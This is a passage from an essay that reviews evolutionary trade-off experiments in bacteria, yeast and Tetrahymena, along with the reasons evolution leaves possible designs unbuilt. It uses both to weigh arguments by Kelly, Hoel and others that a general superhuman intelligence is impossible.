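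Differences in total resources can hide a trade-off between two traits. Imagine​d animals can illustrate this. Two have 10 units of resources and two have 20, and within each pair one animal puts 60% into eggs and 40% into survival, while the other does the reverse. Their figures for eggs and survival are 6 and 4, 4 and 6, 12 and 8, and 8 and 12. Within each pair, the animal with more eggs has lower survival. Across all four, however, the covariance between eggs and survival is +3.75, because the animals with 20 units do well at both. If the budgets were 14 and 16 units, the same shares would give a covariance of −2.01. Similarly, nobody can spend the same money on both a house and a car, but people with large houses tend to have expensive cars.

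A biologist who finds that the best egg-layers are also the best survivors hasn't ruled out that laying eggs reduces survival. A better test is to let one lineage adapt and compare it with its own ancestor. *Hunger Artists*, a study of yeast that had adapted to scarce carbon, uses this comparison. It counts a trade-off only if the adapted lineage is less fit than its ancestor in another environment, not if it merely improved less there than in the environment it adapted to.

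### How bacteria lose abilities they don't use

Even when a population really has become less fit in other environments than its ancestor was, a trade-off may not be the cause. In a trade-off, called antagonistic pleiotropy, the same mutation helps in one environment and harms in another. The loss can also come from mutation accumulation, in which a mutation that would be harmful elsewhere has no effect in the current environment. Selection therefore doesn't remove it, and it may spread by chance or by being inherited with a useful mutation.

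Only antagonistic pleiotropy is a trade-off, because the gain itself causes the loss. Someone who moves to a flat country and forgets how to ski loses the ability through lack of practice, not because they learned something else there.

The best-known attempt to tell the two apart uses twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, which has run since 1988. Every day the researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid, in which glucose is the only source of carbon that the ancestor could use. The ability to live on other foods should therefore be of no use. After 20,000 generations, fitness in competition on glucose had risen by about 70%.

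Cooper and Lenski reported in 2000 that the populations had meanwhile become much worse at using other foods. They measured respiration in small wells, each holding a different food. The losses came early, when fitness on glucose was rising fastest, and affected the same foods in one population after another. Antagonistic pleiotropy would be expected to produce this pattern, at least if the populations were acquiring similar useful mutations.

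Cooper and Lenski also tested whether the populations were losing abilities through accumulated mutations. Some populations had become mutators, with defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold. If accumulated mutations were causing the losses, the mutators should have lost far more abilities than the other populations. They had lost only slightly more, and the difference was not statistically significant. Cooper and Lenski concluded that trade-offs were the main cause.

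Leiby and Marx repeated the respiration test and got a similar pattern. But the test showed a decline on glucose, even though competition and growth measurements both showed that the bacteria had improved. It also didn't detect that a strain in one population had evolved the ability to grow on citrate, another chemical in the liquid. Leiby and Marx therefore measured how fast the bacteria grew on each food in well-mixed liquid, which is closer to the conditions in which they had evolved. Respiration explained only 18% of the variation in growth rate, even after they excluded cases in which bacteria respired without growing or grew without respiring.

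The table counts the combinations of strain and food in which evolved bacteria grew faster or slower than the ancestor. (The figures for non-mutators at 20,000 generations and mutators at 50,000 come from subtracting the published counts from the totals.)

| | Non-mutators: faster | Non-mutators: slower | Mutators: faster | Mutators: slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 generations | 118 | 58 | 47 | 41 |
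| 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 | 39 | 115 |

At 20,000 generations, gains outnumbered losses in both groups. By 50,000 generations, five of the seven mutators had become worse on essentially every alternative food, while the non-mutators still had more gains than losses. This pattern fits mutation accumulation, which takes time and goes faster when there are more mutations. The gains are more striking because Leiby and Marx had mostly chosen foods on which the respiration test had shown losses.

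They also tested the bacteria at 30°C. Random mutations tend to make proteins less stable, and an unstable protein may work at 30°C but not at 37°C. If the mutators' proteins had become less stable, the lower temperature should restore some lost abilities. Mutators that could no longer grow on a food at 37°C grew on it at 30°C in 35 of 61 cases, compared with only 6 of 23 for non-mutators.

Some of the gains may be adaptations to foods other than glucose. The bacteria excrete acetate, and dying cells leak their contents, so the populations had small amounts of other foods. By 20,000 generations the strongest and most widespread gain was on acetate, and a defender of trade-offs could fairly say that selection had favoured it. Even so, the losses that the trade-off premise requires would be missing.

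Leiby and Marx do not deny that antagonistic pleiotropy occurs. Every population lost the ability to use the sugar ribose early on, and several got worse on maltose. They also note that bacteria have specialised within tens or hundreds of generations in other experiments, where the environment varied from place to place, offered several foods at once or kept a food scarce. Selection there acts in several directions at once, and trade-offs appear to dominate. They say the only sure way to identify the cause of a particular loss is to engineer individual mutations and measure their effects, which they had not done.

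*The Origins of Specialization*, a commentary on these results, suggests that bacteria stay good at eating foods they hardly ever meet because they still need some of the same chemical pathways. A cell living on glucose must build all its parts from it, so selection preserves the pathways for doing this, some of which also help to break down other foods. An early screen of the best-studied strain from these populations showed 171 relative gains in respiration and 32 losses, although respiration tests have the same weakness here. In a later dissertation on the same populations, Nkrumah Grant similarly reports that after 50,000 generations in which nothing selected for growth without oxygen, the bacteria had kept and improved this ability because it is correlated with growth in oxygen.

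When Leiby and Marx compared foods by how much their chemical processing overlapped with that of glucose, the overlap did not predict which abilities would improve or decline. *Experimental evolution of the grain of metabolic specialization in yeast* states the general principle that similar tasks are less likely to interfere with each other, so one might have expected foods that resemble glucose to do best. If it were generally possible to tell in advance which tasks conflict, it should have been easy in this case.

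### Adapting to heat and cold

Trade-offs should be more likely for temperature than for food, because a bacterium is always exposed to temperature but not to every food. A protein flexible enough to work in the cold also tends to unfold in the heat. Models of thermal adaptation usually assume such a trade-off, although Knies (2009) described the evidence for a trade-off between specialists and generalists as weak.

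Bennett and Lenski tested whether adapting to one temperature reduces fitness at another, using 24 lines of *E. coli*. From an ancestor that had spent 2,000 generations at 37°C, they evolved six populations under each of four regimes: 32°C, 37°C, 42°C, and a daily alternation between 32°C and 42°C. After another 2,000 generations, they took one strain from each population and kept it at 20°C for 2,000 more. They then measured how each line's fitness had changed at 20°C and at 40°C.

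At 20°C, average fitness rose by about 12 percentage points relative to the common ancestor, and 22 of the 24 lines improved significantly. At 40°C, average fitness fell by about 9 points, but only 15 of the 24 lines had a significant loss. Eight had no significant change, and one became significantly fitter at 40°C while adapting to 20°C. Bennett and Lenski hadn't expected the gain, so they measured that line again with twice as many replicates and found it again.

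Bennett and Lenski also tested whether lines that gained more in the cold lost more in the heat, as would be expected if gains and losses came from one budget, an idea Levins called the principle of allocation. The correlation was 0.006, effectively zero. The line with the largest gain at 20°C had no significant loss at 40°C. They concluded that it "cannot be necessary" for every change that helps in the cold to do harm in warmer conditions.

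A larger experiment tested the opposite change, from moderate temperatures to heat. In *Different tradeoffs result from alternate genetic adaptations to a common environment*, Rodríguez-Verdugo, Carrillo-Cisneros and colleagues (2014) studied 114 strains of *E. coli* that had evolved separately for 2,000 generations at 42.2°C, close to the highest temperature the ancestor could tolerate. Fitness at that temperature had risen about 40% on average. At 20°C, 56% of the strains were less fit than the ancestor, 42% were indistinguishable from it and one was fitter.

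Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues also found the range of temperatures in which each strain could maintain its numbers. For the ancestor, this was 18°C to about 42°C. Nearly all the evolved strains could persist at 45°C. About half of them had lost the coldest degree or two of the ancestor's range, so their whole range had moved upwards. The other half could still live at 18°C, so their range had widened.

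The genetic part of the study comes closest to the test that Leiby and Marx asked for. Most of the strains had adapted through one of two sets of mutations, one involving the gene *rpoB* and the other the gene *rho*. Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues engineered single mutations from each set into the ancestor. The *rpoB* mutation raised fitness at 42.2°C and lowered it at 18°C, which is antagonistic pleiotropy. The *rho* mutation had no detectable effect at 18°C.

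Whether heat tolerance made these bacteria less fit in the cold depended at least partly on how they acquired it. Hoel reasons as if being fitter in the heat simply meant being less fit in the cold, however the tolerance arose.

The difference between the two sets may be less clear-cut than this suggests. In *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress*, researchers put such heat-adapted strains through a second phase of evolution and then retested them at 42.2°C. Their fitness there was 11% lower on average than at the start of that phase. The *rho* lines lost 8.5% and the *rpoB* lines 15%, but that difference was not statistically significant. Seven of the ten groups of lines had a significant loss, so trade-offs were again common but not universal.

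Defenders of the premise can point to other cases. Cooper, Bennett and Lenski (2001), in *Evolution of Thermal Dependence of Growth Rate of Escherichia coli Populations*, measured the twelve glucose populations over a wide range of temperatures after 20,000 generations at a constant 37°C. They judged antagonistic pleiotropy a more likely cause of the populations' thermal specialisation than mutation accumulation. *Constraints in temperature adaptation reinforce differences in thermal niche* reports that the soil bacterium *Bacillus mycoides* lost fitness at 15°C after evolving at 30°C, and presents this as evidence of a trade-off. But the same lines had not become measurably fitter at 30°C, so the loss looks more like decay than a trade-off.

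Some of the clearest exceptions come from organisms other than bacteria. *Correlated responses to selection across diverse environments during experimental evolution* reports an experiment in which populations of *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled pond organism, evolved for 4,000 generations at either 24°C or 37°C. All of them came to grow faster at both temperatures. The populations that evolved at 37°C even improved slightly more at 24°C than those that evolved at 24°C (191% against 187%). The paper also cites a similar result in flies, where populations that evolved at 24°C tolerated 16°C better than those that evolved at 16°C.

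*Temperature affects the repeatability of evolution in the microbial eukaryote Tetrahymena thermophila* suggests that *Tetrahymena* improved everywhere, while *E. coli* often lost fitness in other environments, partly because the *E. coli* had adapted to the laboratory for longer beforehand. The *E. coli* ancestor had spent 2,000 generations there, so it had already made many of the improvements that help under any laboratory conditions. The *Tetrahymena* came from wild strains that had spent only about 500 generations in the laboratory, so they still had many general improvements left to make. For the first 2,000 generations of the experiment, their gains at the two temperatures rose together. After that, the populations at 24°C began to adapt specifically to that temperature.

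This fits Levins's picture well. The *Tetrahymena* populations started deep inside the cloud and could move both up and to the right, while *E. coli* started nearer the edge. This also fits a more cautious version of the trade-off idea. Bennett and Lenski quote the biologist Richard Sibly, who wrote that organisms eventually reach limits, where they may be able to improve one trait only at the expense of others.

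The outcome also depends on which traits selection favours. According to *Evolution of thermal performance curves*, a meta-analysis of selection experiments, populations of another single-celled organism, *Paramecium caudatum*, evolved into a "superior generalist" when exposed to random daily switches between high and low temperatures. The generalist did at least as well as populations that had specialised in either temperature. The bacterium *Serratia marcescens* gave similar results, and its generalists also coped better with new environments and stresses. However, they had become less invasive and less virulent, losses that the temperature measurements alone would not have shown.

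### A thousand species of yeast

Laboratory evolution covers only thousands of generations, so it may miss trade-offs that build up slowly. Comparing species that separated long ago should reveal them. Opulente, LaBella and colleagues made this comparison in *Genomic factors shape carbon and nitrogen metabolic niche breadth across Saccharomycotina yeasts* (2024), using a group of yeasts that has been diversifying for more than 400 million years. They assembled genomes for 1,154 strains from 1,051 species, nearly every known species in the group, and measured how fast 853 of the strains grew on each of 18 carbon sources, mostly sugars.

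Opulente and colleagues classed 95 strains as generalists, which could typically live on 12 of the carbon sources, and 110 as specialists, which could typically live on 4. For each carbon source, they called the top quarter of growth rates fast and the bottom quarter slow. If being able to live on many carbon sources meant growing more slowly on each, the specialists should have grown faster on the few they could use.

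| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| All growth rates: fast | 15% | 33% |
| All growth rates: slow | 38% | 20% |
| Each strain's best food only: fast | 9% | 43% |

The last row is the fairest to specialists because it includes only each strain's result on its best food, yet the gap between specialists and generalists is wider there. No specialist was the fastest grower on any of the 18 foods. Generalists on carbon also tended to be generalists on nitrogen, although a fixed budget might suggest that more breadth in one would mean less in the other.

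Generalist yeasts had more genes, with an average of about 36 more for each additional carbon source they could use. Specialists had repeatedly arisen by losing genes and abilities, while generalists had kept theirs or gained new ones. The specialists therefore resemble the mutators in the glucose experiment more than yeasts highly adapted to a few carbon sources.

But as in van Noordwijk and de Jong's model, yeast species may differ so much in how efficiently they take in and process food that the generalists do better at everything, like the rich animals in the example. Each yeast could still face a trade-off between foods, even if comparing species doesn't reveal it. Opulente and colleagues measured growth in the laboratory, which is only one part of fitness. A specialist might grow fastest on something in its natural home that wasn't among the 18 foods, or survive there for reasons unrelated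 to growth rate, such as tolerating a poison that kills its competitors.

Still, this gives little support to the slogan about the jack of all trades. If the generalists grow faster because they have larger budgets, then budgets can differ enough between species to outweigh any disadvantage of breadth. For the question of whether one system can outperform another at many things at once, that is more relevant than whether each system has an internal trade-off.

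### How much of the premise survives

Goldfeder and colleagues qualify the premise with "often", which is a fair summary of the experiments. They cite a 1988 review by Futuyma and Moreno for the premise, and a 2012 review by Forister and colleagues for the claim that a generalist never has the ideal combination of traits for any one environment. The 2012 review is odd support because it is mostly about plant-eating insects and describes a move away from explanations based on simple genetic trade-offs. It puts more weight on complicated genetics and on interactions with other species, such as the predators and parasites an insect meets on a particular plant.

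Hoel's claim that greater fitness in one environment necessarily reduces fitness in others is false if it applies to every pair of environments. One of Bennett and Lenski's lines gained fitness at both 20°C and 40°C, and every *Tetrahymena* population gained fitness at both of its temperatures.

Hoel could reply that fitness must have fallen in some other environment, as it did when *Serratia* became less virulent. Nobody can test a bacterium in every environment, so this reply makes the premise nearly impossible to refute. It also makes the premise much less interesting, because the loss may occur in an environment that the organism will never meet, or may be too small to matter.

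A better reply is that the premise is about the edge of the fitness set. An organism that has used up all the improvements that help everywhere must pay for any further gain, and the contrast between *E. coli* and *Tetrahymena* suggests that something like this does happen. This version is probably what most biologists have in mind when they speak of trade-offs. It allows a great deal that the original premise forbids, because a creature inside the edge can improve at many things together, and a creature with a larger budget has an edge further out. To use it against a particular generalist, one would have to know how close that generalist is to the edge and what its budget is. (Machines have different budgets and may be able to enlarge them more easily, which is a question about AI systems and not about bacteria.)

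If a gain in fitness in one environment does not necessarily reduce fitness in others, the premise alone no longer rules out a universal organism. A defender of the argument has to show separately that no organism could be highly fit in every environment, even though many individual gains come without reducing fitness elsewhere. The main evidence is that nobody has ever seen such an organism, but this could be either because none is possible or because evolution has never produced one.

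## Why evolution leaves possible designs unbuilt

One of Kelly's own examples counts against the step from "evolution never produced it" to "it cannot exist". Kelly writes that flapping wings inspired the inventors of artificial flight, but that they built a propeller bolted to a wide fixed wing, a way of flying unknown in biology. He expects engineers to invent modes of thinking equally unknown in nature. Yet when he turns to the limits of intelligence, he asks "Why can't we be at the maximum?" One could have asked the same about birds, which were the fastest fliers on Earth until the twentieth century, even though much faster flight was possible.

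Natural selection would be unlikely to produce a universal organism even if one were possible. It acts on how well organisms do where they live, so being able to survive in the Sahara would not help an orca leave more offspring. Even if some combination of genes would make an animal fit everywhere, no population has lived in enough environments for selection to favour the whole combination.

### How possible designs go missing

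Selection tends to preserve a variant only if it helps the organisms that have it now, so a design that is useless until complete may never appear. In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg say they think the human appendix may survive for this reason. It does little for the immune system, and before surgery was available, appendicitis was life-threatening, often at a young age. They explain that people would probably have been better off without an appendix, but a smaller one becomes infected more easily, so each step towards losing it would have made matters worse. Such a design is at a local optimum, where every small change makes it worse even if some large change would make it better.

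A large change could happen all at once, but this is very unlikely. Suppose a useful organ needs three new mutations, and having only one or two of them is slightly harmful. If each arises in one birth out of 100 million, all three arise together in one birth out of $10^{24}$, and only about $10^{11}$ people have ever been born. The real odds are better than this because a mildly harmful mutation sometimes persists by chance until the next one arises. Engineers avoid this problem by working backwards from a finished design, so the intermediate stages, such as a half-built car, don't have to be useful.

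Even the rules of inheritance can prevent a good outcome. A person with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resists malaria, while a person with two copies has sickle-cell anaemia. Where malaria is common, a population would do best if everyone had exactly one copy. But when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children get two and another quarter get none.

Selection can only modify the body a species already has. In the vertebrate eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes the blind spot. Octopus eyes evolved separately, with the fibres behind the retina, and have no blind spot. So an eye without a blind spot is possible, but no vertebrate has one, probably because rearranging the retina would take many generations with worse eyesight.

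Cells can't make some materials. Bacteria can produce microscopic metal crystals, but no organism can join them into solid metal, so no animal has a titanium skeleton. Diamond teeth would be at least as hard to grow. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about 20 times the energy that a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, the compound that powers most of its reactions.

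Yudkowsky used a similar example in his MIRI reply to Chollet. He wrote that natural selection never built animals with steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no easy series of small changes leads to them, but human engineers still build skyscrapers and cars. Steel bones are a slightly awkward example, since steel is about four times as dense as bone and doesn't heal, so an animal might be worse off with them. Skyscrapers benefit from steel because they don't have to move or repair themselves.

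Useful changes that selection can reach still take time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% advantage needs about 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time our species has existed. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning that it helps only those who inherit two copies, but their figure fits a mutation that also helps those with one copy. A recessive one would take about a thousand times longer, because at first almost nobody would have two copies. The ability to digest milk in adulthood had a much larger advantage once people kept dairy animals, but *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports that only about 35% of adults have it after 5,000 to 10,000 years of selection.

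Some abilities are possible but use more energy than they help an animal gain. Bats that hunt in open air, with few obstacles to steer around, have relatively small brains. Other bats have larger ones, so bats can evolve them, but a larger brain apparently wouldn't help an open-air hunter catch enough extra food to fuel it.

Other abilities are missing because no environment selected for them. Human ancestors faced almost no selection specifically for reading or arithmetic, and Bostrom and colleagues think that relatively minor changes to the brain might greatly improve both. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Chollet's example of a human brain in an octopus's body. Our ancestors never found themselves in randomly chosen bodies, so evolution never selected for brains that could control them. If the human brain failed in the octopus, that would not show that the problem has no solution.

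Selection also favours reproduction, which often differs from capability. People would benefit from being able to switch off their fertility at will, and contraceptives show that this is possible, but a gene for it would hardly spread. Peacocks would probably do better as a species if they all had smaller tails, but a single peacock that saved energy by growing a small tail would fail to attract peahens, so large tails persist once they are common.

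Finally, competitors may already occupy the niches a new design would need. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 100 million years, and few of them grew larger than a badger. After all the dinosaurs except birds died out, mammals evolved into elephants and whales. A mammal as big as an elephant had been physically possible before then, but its medium-sized ancestors would have had to compete with dinosaurs already well adapted to that size. Engineers, by contrast, can keep improving a new design before it is able to compete. The first cars broke down constantly, but their makers kept improving them while horses did most of the transport.

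### Why animals don't have wheels

Wheels are a favourite example in this debate, but biologists disagree about why animals lack them. One explanation is that no animal could grow one. Wolchover's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* reports that Richard Dawkins thought it obvious that blood vessels and nerves leading into a freely turning wheel would tie themselves in knots. Stephen Jay Gould likewise argued that the structures animals have inherited prevent them from growing wheels.

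Jared Diamond was not convinced that a wheel would need a blood supply. In a 1983 *Nature* article, he pointed out that claws, hair and scales have none, so an animal might grow a wheel from similar dead material. *Toilets and Wheeled Elephants* (alpines, 1983), a post on the early discussion network Usenet, quotes the article at length. Diamond then asked whether a rat would be better off with retractable roller skates. The skates would sink into soft ground, and in vegetation the rat would spend most of its time going around things with them retracted. Small wheels also can't climb over large obstacles, which rules out wheeled ants in most habitats.

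Wheels save energy, but mostly on hard, flat surfaces. A person on a bicycle uses a fifth of the energy they would use to walk the same distance, and less than half as much per gram of body weight as a salmon uses to swim it. But rolling resistance is five to eight times greater on medium to hard soil than on concrete, and ten to fifteen times greater on sand, so a cyclist could lose much of this advantage off the road.

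The anatomist Michael LaBarbera similarly attributed the absence of wheels to the vast difference between natural terrain and a true road, according to McCourt's *Why Don't Animals Have Wheels?* (1988). He also thought that organisms have evolved to use rotation wherever it is a feasible way of getting around. Science Musings' *The nature of the wheel is just not in our nature* illustrates this claim with a small crustacean from Panama whose legs are too short for walking on land. When waves throw it onto a beach, it somersaults backwards, rolling along the hard, smooth sand for almost half of each turn. About half of all known bacteria have a flagellum, a corkscrew-shaped tail that a rotary motor turns, making it a microscopic propeller. For larger animals, the closest thing to a wheel is the ball of dung that a scarab beetle rolls, according to *Scarab beetles at the interface of wheel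 invention in nature and culture?* (2008).

If LaBarbera and Diamond are right, Yudkowsky gave the wrong reason for the absence of wheels. Even if a series of small improvements could have led to a wheel, evolution wouldn't have favoured it, because in most places a wheel would have worked badly as a limb. The example still counts against inferring that a design is impossible because evolution hasn't produced it. But it also gives the sceptics some support, because the wheel is a specialised design that works well on roads and badly elsewhere. After the Roman Empire collapsed and its roads decayed, people in the Middle East and North Africa largely gave up carts for camels. Wheels became so useful to us partly because we changed the environment to suit them, which other animals rarely do on a similar scale.

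Human inventors also had trouble with the wheel. A thick axle creates too much friction and a thin one breaks, and the axle has to fit closely in its holes, which required metal tools. In Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel*, the expert Anthony says that people could not have developed the wheel and axle in phases. The earliest builders solved the axle problem by making their wagons narrow, so the axles could be short and fairly thin. The lack of a path of small improvements delays engineers too, but they can get around it by imagining a cart that doesn't exist yet.

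Kelly's propeller is a similar case. By Diamond's figures, ship propellers turn about 60% of the power put into them into thrust, and typical aircraft propellers up to 90%. A flexible foil that swings from side to side, like a fish's tail, can reach 96 to 98%, and large fish do. Diamond concluded that the real puzzle was why engineers had failed to develop such foils. Yet a propeller aircraft can carry a hundred people faster than any bird flies over the same distance, because its engines burn fuel far faster than any bird could eat. A design that is less efficient than an evolved one can still do much more if it has enough energy, and the same could be true of a machine that thinks less efficiently than a brain.

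### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg turned this kind of reasoning into a test for proposed medical enhancements, such as drugs that improve memory. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why humans have not already evolved to have the proposed improvement. They take the question seriously because evolution produced brains more complex and capable than anything engineers had designed. Someone who can't answer it should suspect that the enhancement has a hidden drawback.

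Sleep shows how the test works. If people slept only to save energy, those who took a drug to stay awake would just need some extra food, which is now cheap. But sleep has other functions that researchers understand poorly, so the drug might do serious harm.

Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of explanation for why evolution hasn't already produced a proposed improvement. The first is that trade-offs have changed. For example, people evolved to survive on scarce food, but many now have plenty, so they may be able to support a brain that uses more energy. The second is that people value things that selection doesn't favour, such as happiness or contraception. The third is that evolution could not produce the improvement, because it lacked the materials, was stuck at a local optimum or hadn't had enough time.

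All three reasons apply to a broader intelligence. A machine can get its energy from a power station instead of from food. Its owners may want it to prove theorems or design drugs, abilities that would have done little to help a hunter-gatherer have more children. And Bostrom and Sandberg think evolution probably couldn't have produced silicon chips, even if they would have been very useful.

The answer about silicon is incomplete, however. Bostrom and Sandberg hold that showing evolution could not use a particular material isn't enough if it could have achieved the same effect by other means. Perhaps it could have made people more intelligent with more or better-connected neurons. Anyone who gives the silicon answer also has to explain why brains didn't improve further in these ways.

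Passing the test removes one reason to expect failure, as Bostrom and Sandberg say, but it doesn't guarantee success. Their first two answers work best for small adjustments to something that already functions, which they compare to fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads. That is far easier than designing a car from scratch. Someone building an artificial mind has no working brain to adjust, so they have to do much more of the designing.

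### What limits the size and speed of brains

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an early reply to Kelly and Hoel, tries to explain why brains didn't improve further. It argues that many limits on human intelligence exist because the brain is an organ in an animal's body. Kaura (the name a commenter uses for the author) grants that some trade-offs may be unavoidable for any mind, but argues that an artificial mind could give up a great deal that only an animal needs.

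Brain size is the clearest example. Kaura writes that a larger brain would use more energy and produce more heat, and that a baby's head has to fit through a birth canal that can't easily widen in an animal that walks upright. Bostrom and Sandberg also cite energy and birth as limits. The brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and about 60% in newborns, whose mothers have to supply it. Caesarean sections have partly removed the limit on head size, which doesn't apply to computers.

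Elephants and many whales have much larger brains than people, so human brains are not as large as biology allows. But Bostrom and Sandberg give a correlation of only about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in people, or about 0.4 in the 2021 version of their argument, so brain size would account for only 11 to 16% of the variation in ability.

Kaura also thinks neurons in the human cortex are already close to the smallest size at which they can signal reliably. Smaller, more densely packed neurons seem to help with complex information, presumably because signals have less far to travel. But neurons send signals by opening ion channels, tiny pores in their membranes, and in a small enough cell, a few channels opening at random can set off a false signal. Very small transistors also leak current and become unreliable, but this begins at a much smaller scale. A transistor is hundreds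 of times narrower than the body of a typical neuron, although one neuron also does much more than one transistor.

Kaura also argues that in a sufficiently complex brain, signals would travel along axons, the long fibres that connect neurons, too slowly for an animal that has to react in the wild. At 10 metres per second, a plausible speed for long connections in the brain, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 3,000 kilometres in that time. A machine the size of a building could therefore pass a signal from one end to the other much faster than a brain can, even if its parts were no more capable than neurons.

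Kaura conceded that brains still had strong advantages over supercomputers in many fairly low-level tasks, mostly because they do so many things in parallel. Kaura thought it might take more than a few decades to combine that kind of organisation with better hardware. The concession is reasonable, because faster signals are of little use to a system that isn't organised to compute the right things.

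Kaura is more speculative about savants, whose deficits Hoel had taken as evidence of trade-offs between mental abilities. Kaura notes that some savants function very well, including some who acquired their talent suddenly, for example after an injury. Kaura compares the sudden change to a random shove that lands a brain on a higher hill, one that evolution would probably not have found by small steps. Such shoves usually do serious damage, because far more changes to a brain harm it than improve it. Highly functional savants would be hard to explain if the trade-offs were unavoidable. But such savants are rare and may have subtle deficits that nobody has measured, so they are weak evidence against a trade-off.

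### Limits that bind engineers too

Some designs are missing from nature because they are impossible. For example, no animal or machine can run without taking in energy. If Kelly had asked whether a fish's tail was near the maximum, the answer would have been yes. A large fish can turn 96 to 98% of its power into thrust, so an engineer could gain at most four percentage points.

Human eyesight is also close to a physical limit. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening, so two points blur together if the angle between them is smaller than about

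$$\theta = 1.22\,\frac{\lambda}{D}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $D$ is the width of the opening. For green light and a pupil 3 millimetres wide, this gives 0.77 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). A person with normal eyesight can distinguish points about 1 arcminute apart. No ordinary camera with an equally small opening will do much better, whatever its maker knows about optics. But a telescope with a mirror 2.4 metres wide can distinguish points 800 times closer together, because the formula limits what an eye of a given size can see and does not limit the size of the eye. Animals can't grow mirrors that wide, while engineers can build them.

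Mathematics also imposes limits, as a reader with a background in statistics noted in a comment on the *organic lunches* essay. Sorting a list of $N$ items by comparing pairs takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. For a million items in random order, that means about 18.5 million comparisons on average. Anyone can learn only so much from a fixed amount of noisy data, and trying to extract more only produces false patterns. Kelly similarly argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. These limits would also apply to a superintelligence, but they matter less where they still allow strong performance. An ordinary laptop, for example, can make 18.5 million comparisons in a few seconds at most.

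A design's absence from nature is more likely to reflect a limit that also applies to engineers if the explanation doesn't depend on cells, genes or ancestry. The optical formula involves none of these, whereas the birth canal is explained by hips and the blind spot by how the first vertebrate eyes developed. Comparing species with separate histories also helps. If they all stop at about the same level, physics is a plausible reason. If one has something the others lack, as the octopus does, the others probably inherited the problem. Where there is a formula for the limit, one can calculate how close the best organism has come to it.

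Physics does supply such a formula for computation. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits per second at that minimum. It has something like $10^{14}$ synapses (the connections between neurons), each handling perhaps one signal per second. Even if each signal involved erasing a thousand bits, the brain would erase tens of thousands of times fewer bits than its energy allows. These figures are rough, and they concern the energy needed for computation, not how much intelligence it would produce. So Kelly could still say that extra computation soon stops helping.

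Building something that outperforms people can show that they are not at a limit, even without a formula for that limit. Yudkowsky notes in the MIRI reply that AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with no record of human games, taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person. The best human players were therefore not close to the limit, even though people had accumulated Go knowledge over many generations. However, AlphaGo Zero specialized in Go, so it doesn't show that one machine could surpass people at many things at once.

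## Whether human intelligence is a specialised adaptation

Humans are the obvious candidate for a general intelligence produced by evolution. Their brains evolved while they gathered roots and hunted antelope, but can also prove theorems. No other animal plays Go or writes programs that play it. If human intelligence is general, even in the modest sense that people can learn a broad set of tasks, then the mapping premise, which likens intelligence to fitness, looks doubtful.

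Many evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, have argued that selection could not have built a general-purpose mind. Goldfeder and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the tasks people fail at.

### The case against a general-purpose mind

The anthropologist Donald Symons said that there is no general problem solver because there is no general problem. Wheeler and Atkinson quote this remark in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, along with the comparison that no single organ could pump blood, digest food and nourish an embryo, and no single kitchen device could broil, freeze and chop. Similarly, finding water and escaping a snake require solutions that have little in common, and an animal never has to solve the problem of surviving in general.

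The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argue that the mind consists mostly of mechanisms that each evolved for one kind of task, such as recognising faces, choosing a mate or avoiding poisonous plants. Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, calls this view massive modularity, where a module is one of these specialised mechanisms.

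One of Cosmides and Tooby's arguments, in *Origins of domain specificity* (1994), is that a mechanism with one job can be fast and reliable, while a mechanism with two different jobs has to compromise. Their example is the vervet monkey, which has three main predators and a different alarm call for each. A vervet should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand up and search the grass if there is a snake. With a single call, the listeners wouldn't know what to do. They conclude that a jack of all trades is "necessarily a master of none", which is the trade-off premise applied to minds.

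They also argue that a mind with no specialised parts could never learn how to behave, even if efficiency didn't matter.

1. To learn by trial and error, an animal has to be able to tell success from failure.
2. What counts as success differs from one area of life to another. Having sex with a close relative is an error, for example, but helping a close relative usually isn't.
3. The only thing that all these successes have in common is that they raise the animal's fitness.
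4. No animal can observe how an action affects its fitness, because the effect emerges over many generations.
5. So selection must have built separate standards of success into the mind for separate areas of life.

They illustrate the fourth step with a rule discovered by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. A tendency to help relatives spreads if $C < rB$, where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ is the benefit to the relative (both measured in offspring) and $r$ is how closely the two are related. For full sisters $r$ is 1/2, so a tendency to give up one child for a sister spreads if she has more than two extra children as a result. For first cousins $r$ is 1/8, so the cousin would have to have more than eight. People can't tell these numbers by looking at a relative, and a lifetime is too short to learn the rule from experience.

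The remaining argument is that there are too many options to consider each one. An animal that chooses among ten actions every second has $10^{60}$ possible sequences of actions for the next minute. Evaluating them all would take about $10^{34}$ years, even at a billion billion sequences per second. Nearly all of the sequences are useless and many are fatal. A mind that started with no idea of which options were worth considering would therefore never act.

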